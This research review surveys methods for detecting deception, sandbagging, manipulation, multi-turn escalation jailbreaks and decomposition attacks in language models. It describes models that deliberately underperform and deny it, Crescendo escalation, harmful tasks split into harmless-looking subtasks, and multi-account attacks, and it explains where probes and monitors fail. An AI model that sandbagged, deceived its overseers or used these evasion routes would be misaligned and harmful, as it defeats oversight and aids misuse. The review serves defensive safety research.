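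A simpler method did about as well as the axial probe. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared how likely it was to admit a lie with how likely it was to deny one. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. For hidden goals, a probe may therefore add little to a measure of how likely the model is to confess, even when the model would not confess. The J-lens also revealed a hidden objective through words that the model was ready to say.

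The probe did worst on the model that most resembles Cedar, which makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English and denies it. The AUROC was 0.63, rising to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal until it sees itself acting on it. But the example also puts evidence of the lie into the conversation, which makes the task more like the probe's training task. In either case, the probe was classifying the denial, not the wrong maths answers.

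Another of their tests comes closer to deliberate error. The researchers chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from an "answer key" that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it. They kept replies that followed the hint without mentioning it, and asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. On all but the smallest Qwen model and two of the three Nemotron models, the axial probe and the model's own inclination to confess both told the two cases apart almost perfectly. Since both cases include a hint, the probe can't succeed just by detecting one. But an answer key is also evidence, so some models may have accepted its answer as correct instead of knowingly giving a wrong one.

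The probe's result can also depend on which user the model is talking to. One model promoted a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but flagged only 2 percent of its denials to free users. Perhaps the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An auditor who asked only as a free user would still have concluded that the model had no such goal.

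### A blind audit

In all these tests, the researchers knew which models were lying. Taylor and colleagues removed that advantage by splitting into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and the other team, the auditors, had to identify those two. In the first round, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes based on Apollo's. They judged one of the five models correctly. They distrusted all three honest models and called Cedar, which was sandbagging, "the only model that should be deployed".

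The probes had correctly scored Cedar as more deceptive than a trusted weaker model on many tests. Later analysis showed that Cedar also scored higher without the password than with it, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct. The one exception was noughts and crosses, where Cedar tended to score as more deceptive when it played well than when it blundered.

The auditors had reason for doubt because the probes also responded when an honest model used double negatives or repeated multiple-choice options. Oak, the other sandbagging model, underperformed only on a set of computer security exercises, and its probe scores were no higher than with the password.

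In a second round, the auditors could train the models. A single worked example brought out Cedar's hidden ability, and the auditors ended up right about two of the five models. But honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement alone doesn't prove sandbagging.

### Features labelled "deception"

The auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied a published SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, which both came from that model. By then they knew both were sandbagging, and they didn't apply the SAE to any of the honest models from the game.

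Some of the most active features had suggestive descriptions involving programming errors, hedging and refusal. A feature described as the assistant "acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active in Cedar on tests than on ordinary chats. But on ordinary chats it was less active in Cedar than in the original Llama, and its higher activity on tests appeared only after correcting for this difference. The feature's strength was also only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging.

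The unmodified Llama's most active feature on the tests was described as representing the assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the tests contained no explicit refusals. An auditor who saw that description on an unknown model could easily have wrongly concluded that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors.

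*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deception features activate when a model tells an outright lie. Each model played a party game in which it secretly led one team and the other players asked which side it was on. Lying is the easiest way to win, and all 38 models lied at least once. In Google's published SAEs for Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

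The researchers also strengthened and weakened deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model's role was Slugmaster, but it kept saying "I am a Snail" either way. Weakening a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

One explanation is that the labels describe what texts are about. A feature that fires on stories of betrayal could reasonably be labeled "deception" and still be inactive when the model itself deceives someone, much as the living-room feature didn't fire for living rooms in French text. Or the model may have treated a lie within a game as an ordinary move. The study is small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and it doesn't report how often the features fired during honest play.

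DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. Across 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of SAE activity separated cases where Llama made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. But the features that differed most included features for quantity fields in structured data and for code that executes trades. A trade would differ from a refusal in these ways even without deception, so the separation is weak evidence of a signal for deception.

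### Connections between attention heads

Sandbagging might also show up in how parts of the model work together, which no single direction would capture. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between positions. They gave four models the same 400 exam questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer incorrectly. For each pair of heads, they measured how closely the outputs varied together across questions:

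$$S_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r} \log\left(1 - \rho_{ij,r}^2\right),$$

where the $\rho_{ij,r}$ are correlations between the two heads' main patterns of variation. A single correlation of 0.8 gives a strength of 0.51, while one of 0.3 gives only 0.05.

They kept the strongest quarter of the connections and grouped heads that were closely connected under honest instructions. In all four models and with all four grouping methods, heads had fewer strong connections within their groups when the model sandbagged. In one case, the average head's strong connections within its group fell from 7.0 to 5.9 percent of all the heads it could connect to. The drops ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest instruction changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

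The measure needs hundreds of questions under two known conditions, so it can't identify one deliberate mistake. It's also possible that any unusual instruction would loosen the groups, and rewording the honest prompt doesn't rule this out. An instruction to answer correctly in the style of a pirate would be a better control. Niyigaba and colleagues do show that some of the affected heads matter. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off random heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

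### Several properties, or the prompt that induced them?

This record may be mixed because deception isn't a single property. Bluffing, concealing an ability and denying a secret may produce different patterns in a model's activations, so a probe for one would miss the others. Natarajan and colleagues favour this view, and their targeted probes partly support it. When they generated new examples of each of the 16 types, the matching probe was among the three best for 8 types and beat the original probe for 12. But many of the probes' scores were closely correlated, which suggests fewer than 16 underlying properties.

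Detectors may instead learn to recognise the prompt that induced the deception. Natarajan and colleagues take the dominance of the system prompt as a sign that probes capture intent, but a probe that had only learned to recognise an instruction would produce the same result. The original probe tends to flag harmless fiction, which fits this explanation well because a story can resemble an instruction to pretend without deceiving anyone.

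A clean test would vary the kind of lie and its cause separately. If only the kind matters, a probe should detect the same lie whether a prompt or training produced it. A probe that has only learned to detect the prompt should fail without it. Cooney and colleagues ran part of this test with the secret about gender. The Apollo probe missed the lie even when a prompt produced it, which suggests that it fails on this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe detected the prompted lie but did much worse on trained models, which suggests that the cause of the lie matters, unless training had left the models with a weaker belief.

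The FIBS results suggest that probes can avoid learning the prompt. Most of the trained models had no instruction to lie in their context, and probes trained on a wide range of falsehoods still caught many of their false denials. This is compatible with deception being several properties, since 28 sources of training data would cover more of them than one pair of instructions. It also matches the results for harmful requests, where changing the training contrast helped more than changing the classifier. No comparable training set exists yet for deliberate wrong answers. Building one would require labels for individual mistakes, which even a password doesn't provide.

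## Can they follow manipulation or escalation over a conversation?

A lie can fit in a single reply, but escalation and manipulation build up over many messages, each of which may look fine by itself. In escalation, a user leads the model step by step toward something it would refuse if asked directly, while in manipulation the model tries to influence the user over the course of the conversation.

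### What a single-turn probe makes of escalation

Suppose a publisher's chatbot must not reveal how an unreleased novel ends. A user who asks for the ending gets a refusal. A more patient user asks what the book is about, then who the main characters are, then which of them appear in the last chapter, and then what they discuss there. Each question follows from the chatbot's previous answer, and the final one might be just "And what does she say?"

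Mark Russinovich and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 and called the attack Crescendo. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran an automated version against a small Llama model that other researchers had hardened against harmful requests. It succeeded in 54 percent of attempts, whereas single-prompt attacks had succeeded in 3.8 percent on average in earlier tests.

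To see what happens inside the model, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one reply. The probe, a small neural network, scored each token of the reply separately and was more than 99 percent accurate on tokens held out for testing. They then applied it to the last reply in each of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the reply's words the same but varying how many earlier turns the model read before it.

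The probe tended to classify a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful when the model had read more turns. In four of the five conversations, the share dropped sharply after just one earlier turn. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share rose again.

So context did reach the activations, as the optimistic account predicts, but it moved the score in the wrong direction. The probe had learned what harmful replies look like after a harmful request, and in these conversations no such request came before the reply. A list of banned words would have given the reply the same score regardless of context.

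The results barely changed when the researchers pasted the earlier conversation into one long user message instead of dividing it into turns. When they prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies, it looked more harmful in some conversations and about the same in others.

Five conversations with one small model and its hardened version are not much evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may respond to some other difference between its training data and these conversations. Any earlier conversation, even a harmless one, might lower the score, and testing that would require harmless histories of the same length.

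### Scoring short stretches separately

If earlier turns make a harmful reply look harmless, scoring each message without its history might work better. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* with GradSafe, a detector that compares gradients instead of activations. GradSafe adds the answer "Sure" after a user's message and calculates how the model's parameters would need to change to make that answer more likely. It then measures how closely the direction of this change matches the average for known harmful requests, so it relies on one fixed direction, as a probe does.

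Each conversation's score was the highest given to any run of one or more consecutive user messages. The AUROC was 0.98 for separating 537 attack conversations written by people from 183 harmless conversations written by a language model. It fell to 0.76 when the harmless conversations were 2,000 real ones with a similar spread of lengths, and the threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90 percent of the real harmless ones.

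On the real conversations, scoring one message at a time worked best, and performance fell as the scored stretches got longer, even in long conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution by harmless messages.

Scoring messages one at a time works only when at least one of them looks suspicious. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, this method gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and scoring longer stretches tended to give the attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations. The detector read only the user's messages, so it couldn't use evidence from the model's replies. It was also close to chance on a Qwen model, where the longest stretches did best, so shorter stretches may not be better in general.

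### Measuring the path of the activations

Another approach is to measure how the activations change from turn to turn. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, records the activation $v_t$ at the last token of each user turn, when the model has read the whole conversation so far. These activations form a path, which Kulkarni describes with five numbers:

- the length of the latest step, $\lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert$;
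- the cosine similarity between the last two activations;
- the total length of the path so far;
- the change in step length since the previous turn;
- the average step length.

If the activations after three turns are $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$, the steps have lengths 1 and 2. The five numbers are then 2, 0.71, 3, 1 and 1.5.

The idea is that an attacker has to build trust, change direction and then escalate, and that each change moves the activation. Kulkarni calls the resulting long path "adversarial restlessness". This is compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that escalating conversations stay in a harmless-looking region, because the activation can travel a long way within one region.

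Kulkarni had a language model write the conversations and label each turn as harmless, steering or openly adversarial. A classifier made of many small decision trees then scored each turn, and a conversation was flagged if any turn scored above 0.5. On 797 new conversations from the same source, a classifier that used only the current activation caught 76.2 percent of attacks. Adding the five numbers raised this to 93.8 percent, with 3.5 percent of harmless conversations flagged. Separate classifiers for four models with 24 to 70 billion parameters caught 89 to 96 percent of attacks.

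The classifier needed a separate label for each turn. When every turn had its conversation's label instead, the false-positive rate rose to between 50 and 59 percent, presumably because the classifier learned to treat an attacker's innocent opening questions as attacks.

A classifier trained only on the artificial data flagged 99.1 percent of harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. Kulkarni then added 1,200 of these chats and 300 attacks from a safety benchmark to the training data. The best classifier caught 89.4 percent of attacks in a mixed test set, with a reported false-positive rate of 2.4 percent. But its separate false-positive rates, 2.0 percent for artificial conversations and 5.4 percent for real ones, would average about 4.6 percent over the harmless conversations in that set.

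The mixed result also hides large differences between sources. The classifiers caught at least 99.5 percent of the benchmark's attacks, but the benchmark contains no harmless conversations, so they could have done this just by recognising its style. When the benchmark was left out of training, they caught none of its attacks. On the real chats, they caught 52 to 58 percent of attacks and flagged 5 to 7 percent of harmless conversations.

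Even the real attacks may not test escalation well. Their labels came from a moderation filter that checked each message separately, so an attack whose messages all passed the filter was labeled harmless. These results mostly measure how well the classifiers find conversations that contain at least one openly objectionable message.

Classifiers also transferred poorly between models. When Kulkarni trained them on only the five numbers from one model and applied them to another, the average F1 score was 50.4 percent, which Kulkarni describes as near random, compared with 63 to 73 percent on the model used for training. Each new model would therefore need its own labelled conversations.

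The table compares the best classifier with methods that read only the text, on the mixed test set.

| Method | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and path, Qwen 2.5 32B | 89.4% | 2.4% |
| Word counts, trained on the same data | 95.1% | 58.6% |
| PromptGuard | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| LLM Guard | 29.0% | 27.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.2% | 76.3% |

The last three are ready-made filters that weren't trained on these sources, which put them at a disadvantage. The word counter is a fairer comparison. Its false-positive rate is very high, but a stricter threshold would lower both that rate and the share of attacks it catches. The table therefore doesn't show how many attacks it would catch at a false-positive rate of 2.4 percent.

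The five path numbers alone produce many false positives. On the mixed data, classifiers that used only these numbers caught 87 to 93 percent of attacks but also flagged 57 to 74 percent of harmless conversations. Harmless changes of topic, such as from a recipe to a tax form to a holiday, also move the activations a long way. Kulkarni proposes subtracting the movement found in harmless conversations on the same topics, but leaves this to future work.

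Ideally, a monitor would flag an attack before the harmful request arrives. The classifiers did this in 22 to 26 percent of the artificial attacks, and in 66 to 83 percent of new attacks whose steering phase averaged 6.7 turns instead of 1.9. Longer steering may produce a clearer signal, but it also gives the classifier's score more chances to cross the threshold before the openly harmful turn.

### Text detectors that keep a memory

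A detector can also follow a conversation without reading the model's activations. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, turn each user message into a vector $e_t$ with a small language model. A second network combines this vector with a memory of the earlier messages:

$$h_t = \text{RNN}(h_{t-1}, e_t).$$

The final classifier reads both the memory $h_t$ and the latest message $e_t$.

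Such a memory can respond to the order of messages, as a much simpler version shows. Suppose each message has a suspicion score, and the memory starts at zero. At each message, it keeps 80 percent of its previous value and adds the new score. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 bring it to 5.24, while the same scores in reverse bring it to about 3.62. The mean and maximum of the scores are the same in both cases.

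Albrethsen and colleagues tested their system, DeepContext, on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. They report the share of attacks caught and the share of flags that were correct, and the false-positive rates in the table are calculated from these figures. The last column gives F1 scores on a separate benchmark of single prompts.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 on single prompts |
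|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 3.4% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 1.8% | 0.88 |

DeepContext caught many more attacks than Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano at almost the same false-positive rate. But it also beat every other detector on single prompts, where memory can't help, so some of its advantage must come from its training data or the way it encodes messages. Comparing it with a copy that had the same training but no memory would show how much the memory contributes.

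The attacks were also typically longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of 7 turns compared with 4, and the two sets came from different collections. A network that updates its memory at every turn could easily learn to count turns.

### Length, amount of text and order

Conversation length can make a detector look much better than it is. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show this in *PsychoPass* with 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models. They represented each message as a vector, using either word counts or a neural text encoder, and used features of the path these vectors took to predict which attacks would succeed.

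The AUROC was an almost perfect 0.991. But attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for the full 8 turns, so the classifier could predict the outcome largely from the number of turns. Removing that feature made no difference, because total path length gave the classifier nearly the same information. Kulkarni also dropped turn number to avoid this problem, but kept total path length, which never shrinks as a conversation continues.

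Ozmen and Majumdar then used only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. If length and shape contribute independently and their scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{length}}^2 + d_{\text{shape}}^2}{2}}\right),$$

where each $d$ is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.70 from shape alone means that $d_{\text{shape}}$ is about 0.74. To reach 0.991 with both, $d_{\text{length}}$ has to be about 3.27. Length then accounts for about 95 percent of the sum under the root.

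That share may be too high for attacks in general. Cutting the conversations to six turns removed every attack that had succeeded sooner, leaving about 640 of some 5,240 successes. An attack that needs six turns or more may look more like a failed one than a quick success does, so part of the drop could come from the remaining cases being harder to classify.

After controlling for length, the remaining signal is weak. With the word-count vectors and the better classifier, the method caught 68 percent of successful attacks and flagged about 40 percent of failed ones. It had some value as an early warning, with an AUROC of 0.61 after only two turns. Llama Guard 4, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, scored 0.57 on the full six turns and 0.49 on the first four. But all the conversations were attacks, so these results show how well each method predicts whether an attack will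 succeed, not how well it tells an attacker from an ordinary user. A monitor should flag both successful and failed attacks.

Giving a detector more text to read doesn't reliably help. Albrethsen and colleagues ran four language models as judges, once on whole conversations and once on only the last five messages. Three did worse with the whole conversation, and the fourth did equally well. Llama Guard 4 had the largest difference, with an F1 score of 0.42 on whole conversations and 0.51 on the last five messages. Sheta and colleagues' results on Llama also suggest that longer stretches of text don't reliably help. So if a detector with memory does better, access to more text is probably not the whole reason, though conversation length could still explain the improvement.

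There is a little evidence that the order of messages matters. Two of Ozmen and Majumdar's most reliable features after the length control were the longest run of steadily falling values and the point at which unusually low values appeared, and both depend on message order. A more direct test would shuffle the user's messages, run the model again and see whether the detector's score falls. Shuffling leaves the words and the number of messages unchanged, so a large fall would show that the detector relies on how the conversation develops.

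Harmless conversations that develop in a similar way would be just as useful. *One Turn Too Late* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs attacks with matched harmless conversations and marks the earliest turn at which the model's reply would give the user enough to cause harm. With labels like these, a detector has to flag the right turn and can't succeed just by flagging conversations that are long or about a sensitive subject.

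### When the model works on the user

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a camper, "I'd go for the blue tent". This is honest advice if the assistant has compared the tents and the blue one suits the camper best. The same sentence is manipulative if the shop has told the assistant to clear its stock of blue tents and the assistant hides this. If the camper knows the shop wants to clear its stock, the sentence is ordinary sales talk.

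The definition also covers an assistant that secretly nudges someone to drink more water. To identify *harmful* manipulation, a detector would also need information about the user's interests, such as whether the blue tent is warm enough for the trip.

A model's activations may contain some of these facts. An instruction to sell blue tents would be in the prompt, and a trained preference for them might leave a trace, just as the J-lens found traces of hidden objectives. Earlier messages may show whether the camper knows about the stock. But the activations can reflect the camper's real interests only as far as the conversation reveals them or the model can guess.

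*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over several turns, covers situations such as emotional support, consumer advice and life planning. The risks it tests for in consumer advice include selective presentation of information. This is hard for a token-level detector to catch, because an omitted warning has no tokens to score. The detector would have to find evidence at some other position that the model had represented the warning and withheld it.

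Researchers also have to decide what counts as a positive case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, separates two kinds of harm in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Process harm is the use of manipulative techniques, and the researchers measured it by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages. Outcome harm is a change in people's beliefs or behavior compared with a control group. A manipulative technique can fail, and an honest argument can change someone's mind, so a detector for one kind of harm could be wrong about the other.

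The closest work on activations is about persuasion. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 100 artificial conversations per class. One probe predicted whether the listener had been persuaded. They tested it on conversations between language models and on 401 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to a charity.

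In the artificial conversations, the probe's AUROC was low until near the end and reached 1.0 at the second-to-last turn. In the charity conversations, it peaked around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate, and fell as they moved to practical details and goodbyes. In one conversation, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion dropped sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", then rose at the end when the two wished each other a good day.

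So the probe seems to detect mostly the listener's answer, and it doesn't always distinguish agreement from politeness. In another test that supports this, Jaipersaud and colleagues gave probes only single replies from the artificial conversations. The probe trained on whole conversations correctly classified 91 percent of them as persuaded or not. A probe trained on single replies was right on only 68 percent, because it classified nearly every reply as persuaded. Training on whole conversations therefore helped, but a single reply was usually enough to detect the outcome.

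Most of the original conversations in the test data ended in persuasion, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more in which persuasion failed. A probe could therefore do well on the charity data partly by telling a language model's writing from a person's.

A second probe classified the persuader's approach as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. Over most turns, its results were closer to a stronger language model's than the Llama model's answers were when it was asked directly. But the categories are hard to apply, and agreement between GPT-4 and a human labeller was low. The categories also don't identify manipulation, since an honest fundraiser and a swindler can both appeal to pity.

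No one seems to have published a test of an activation probe for manipulation itself. The J-lens once showed the word "manipulation", but the model was falsifying a score file at the time, not influencing a person. Persuasion probes show that some effects of a conversation can be read from activations, but even a persuasion probe that worked would not distinguish a good teacher from a dishonest salesman.

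A better test could build on the Google DeepMind studies. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal. Researchers could train a probe on conversations like the second kind, so that it couldn't succeed by detecting an instruction to manipulate. The test set could then keep the assistant's words identical and change only the reason for them, as in the tent example. It should also include assistants with a confidential goal that serves the user, such as planning a surprise. Otherwise, a probe that detects any secret would pass.

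## Can a monitor see a harmful plan whose steps are each harmless?

A plan can be harmful even if none of its steps looks worse than the one before. Suppose an escape room has a chat assistant that gives hints but must not reveal the three-digit code for the last lock. The digits are the numbers of candles, windows and clocks in the room. A player asks how many candles there are, then how many windows, then how many clocks. Each question is fair on its own, but answering all three reveals the code.

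This is a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. What a monitor can detect depends on how the requests are spread across conversations. If the player asks all three questions in one conversation, the model has read the first two by the time it reads the third. If the player also asks about parking and the snack bar, the evidence is still there but makes up less of the conversation. If three friends each ask one question on their own phones, no conversation contains more than one digit, and only someone who compares the conversations could see that the group has the code.

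### Refusing the whole task but completing its parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, file storage and other software. The researchers designed each task as a chain of dependent steps, and a language model divided it into an average of six subtasks.

Three guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe content, classified each subtask by itself to check whether it looked harmless. They labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 percent of the subtasks harmless. On a sample of 150 subtasks, human judgments matched the models' labels 95 to 99 percent of the time.

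The remaining 3 percent or so could still matter. If a guard model flags each subtask independently with a probability of 3 percent, it flags at least one step in $1 - 0.97^6$, or about 17 percent, of six-step tasks. It would still be a poor monitor, even if it never flagged a step of a legitimate task, because it would miss the other 83 percent.

Kothamasu and colleagues then gave seven agents each task twice, once as a whole and once as separate subtasks. They cleared the conversation between subtasks, so an agent could connect the steps only through files and other changes it had already made.

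| | Whole task | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents: refused | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Six agents: completed the whole goal | at most 3% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: refused | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: completed the whole goal | 16% | 32% |

In the right-hand column, refusing any one subtask counts as a refusal. Agents that failed to complete a divided task usually failed because they couldn't do the work. A small Llama model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, so the attacker benefits from the stronger agents' abilities as well as their compliance.

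The comparison changes two things at once, because the agents given subtasks also had no memory of earlier subtasks. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated these changes for two harmful goals by giving nine models the same steps in three ways. Attacks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when the steps were in a single message, 26 percent when they were in successive messages of one conversation, and 37.4 percent when they were in separate sessions. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half of the components on a list. Dividing the task and hiding the earlier steps therefore both seem to help an attacker, although two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

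### All the steps in one conversation

A monitor might still detect a harmful plan that the agent misses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor set-ups, all of which read text rather than activations. It uses 582 harmful and 583 harmless lists of requests from 2025 work by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues on lightweight sequential monitors, which reread the conversation as it grows. A language model wrote the agent's replies to these requests and the results of its actions.

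The benchmark also measures whether a monitor flags harm at the right time. Its "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to something concretely harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message conversation, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. In the escape room, nothing is harmful until the code is complete, so the window would contain little more than the third answer.

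The table gives results for four monitors based on Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Harmful conversations caught | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, by itself | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| All requests so far, taken together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
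| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model call picks out as suspicious | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation also helped with models other than Gemma. On all nine models tested both ways, the monitor that judged the requests together had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the one that saw single messages.

The first row is more surprising, because a monitor that sees only one message should not be able to catch 78 percent of plans made of harmless steps. The monitor catches them because many of the steps don't look harmless once the agent carries them out. A language model that read the conversations found a concretely harmful action in about nine out of ten of them. These results are therefore less informative about plans like the one in the escape room than the benchmark's subject suggests.

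Most of the badly timed flags came too early, and no more than 3 percent of harmful conversations got their first flag after the window had closed. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues looked at closely, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a document that a later step would misuse. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no apparent basis. A company that wants to stop a plan before it does damage might welcome the flags on preparation.

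The timing figures in the table use whichever permitted threshold gave the best timing on the test conversations. When the researchers instead chose thresholds on separate conversations, the share of first flags inside the window fell to 38 percent for the monitor that used quotations, 21 percent for the one that judged actions in context and 4 percent for the one that judged requests together. The monitor given single messages stayed at 33 percent. More context helped the monitors recognise harmful conversations but did not reliably help them locate the harm.

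A text monitor also needs more compute to use context. A monitor that rereads everything so far at each of 70 equally long messages reads $1 + 2 + \dots + 70 = 2{,}485$ messages, about 35 times as many as one that reads each message once. A small model can reduce the compute needed, and one with only 2 billion parameters still had an AUROC of at least 0.90.

Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injections hidden in the results of the agent's tools. The monitor that judged the requests together scored 0.52, because it reacted to the injected instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. The monitor that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985.

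### Steps mixed with unrelated requests

In a harder version of the benchmark, each gap between two steps had a 50 percent chance of containing an unrelated, harmless request. A typical plan has seven steps, so this added about three requests. With Gemma, the share of harmful conversations that the monitors caught fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and AUROC changed by at most 0.012. The share of first flags inside the window changed by −5 to +3 points, so the extra requests had little effect on timing. Chen and colleagues had found that unrelated requests made harmful plans harder to recognise, but in their version every second request was unrelated.

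A monitor can easily ignore a few irrelevant requests when it can see the whole conversation. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied much longer histories, with up to 400 separate queries per user. Harmful users sent pieces of difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, while harmless users sent pieces of questions from the same field that models readily answer.

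A guard model that judged one query at a time had an AUROC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of both kinds of query. Because the two kinds are so alike, this is a harder test on harmless-looking steps than the one that produced the 78 percent in the table.

The researchers then gave a monitor some memory of each user. They kept the 30 highest-scoring queries from the user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. The simplest kind of memory, a window of the most recent queries, loses the earlier steps of a plan as other queries arrive.

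A calculation shows why this works better. Suppose 10 steps of a plan are spread evenly among 190 harmless queries. The last 30 queries would contain one or two of the steps. If the scores for steps and for harmless queries follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 means the average step scores one standard deviation above the average harmless query. The 30 highest-scoring queries would contain four or five of the steps, along with about 25 harmless queries.

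The language model that reads those 30 queries still has to identify how the steps fit together. Using the guard model to read them raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79, while using a much larger Llama model raised it from 0.71 to 0.86. Adding more harmless queries still worsened every version's results, because more of them score highly by chance.

### Steps spread over sessions, accounts or models

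A company can follow a user's queries across sessions if they come from one account. Isak and Dressman compared three text monitors on 336 such histories, about half of them attacks. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the attacks. One that read the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 72.0 percent, and the researchers' own monitor, Magnet, caught 75.0 percent. For each monitor, about 95 percent of the flags were correct. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but Magnet caught only about five more attacks than the 20-message monitor.

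Magnet works like a checklist. Experts list the components that a harmful goal requires, and a language model marks which of them the assistant supplied in each session. If $v_j$ is the list of ones and zeros for session $j$, the user's record after $n$ sessions is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts once any session has supplied it. With the escape room's checklist of candles, windows and clocks, sessions marked $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ produce the record $(1,1,1)$. Ten questions about candles still produce only $(1,0,0)$. The monitor flags a user whose record covers a large enough share of some list.

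This record is based on what the user has obtained, whatever reason they gave, and it can reveal a plan even when no single session looks suspicious. But it can detect only plans that an expert has listed in advance, and both kinds of attack tested in the experiment were on the lists.

The record also never shrinks. Suppose that in each session, an innocent user has a 1 percent chance of supplying each of three components, independently. The record has a 0.6 percent chance of being complete after 20 sessions and an 86 percent chance after 300. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attacks had little effect on the monitors, but that test doesn't show how often an innocent heavy user would supply all the components.

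Someone with several accounts can evade any monitoring that tracks each user separately. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the company's Claude Code agent against thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

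The researchers' own experiments used computer security exercises as stand-ins for attacks. An ordinary text monitor caught nearly all attacks whose steps were in one conversation, but only about 20 percent of those split among several agents with separate conversations. The steps in the split attacks were also described as ordinary engineering work, so the missing context may not explain the whole difference.

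Their monitor searches for related requests across accounts as they arrive:

1. An ordinary text monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. A separate model turns the request and its context into a vector, and the system adds it to the group with the most similar centre, or starts a new group if none is close.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests.
4. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those requests together. It also does this when a single new request scores high enough by itself.

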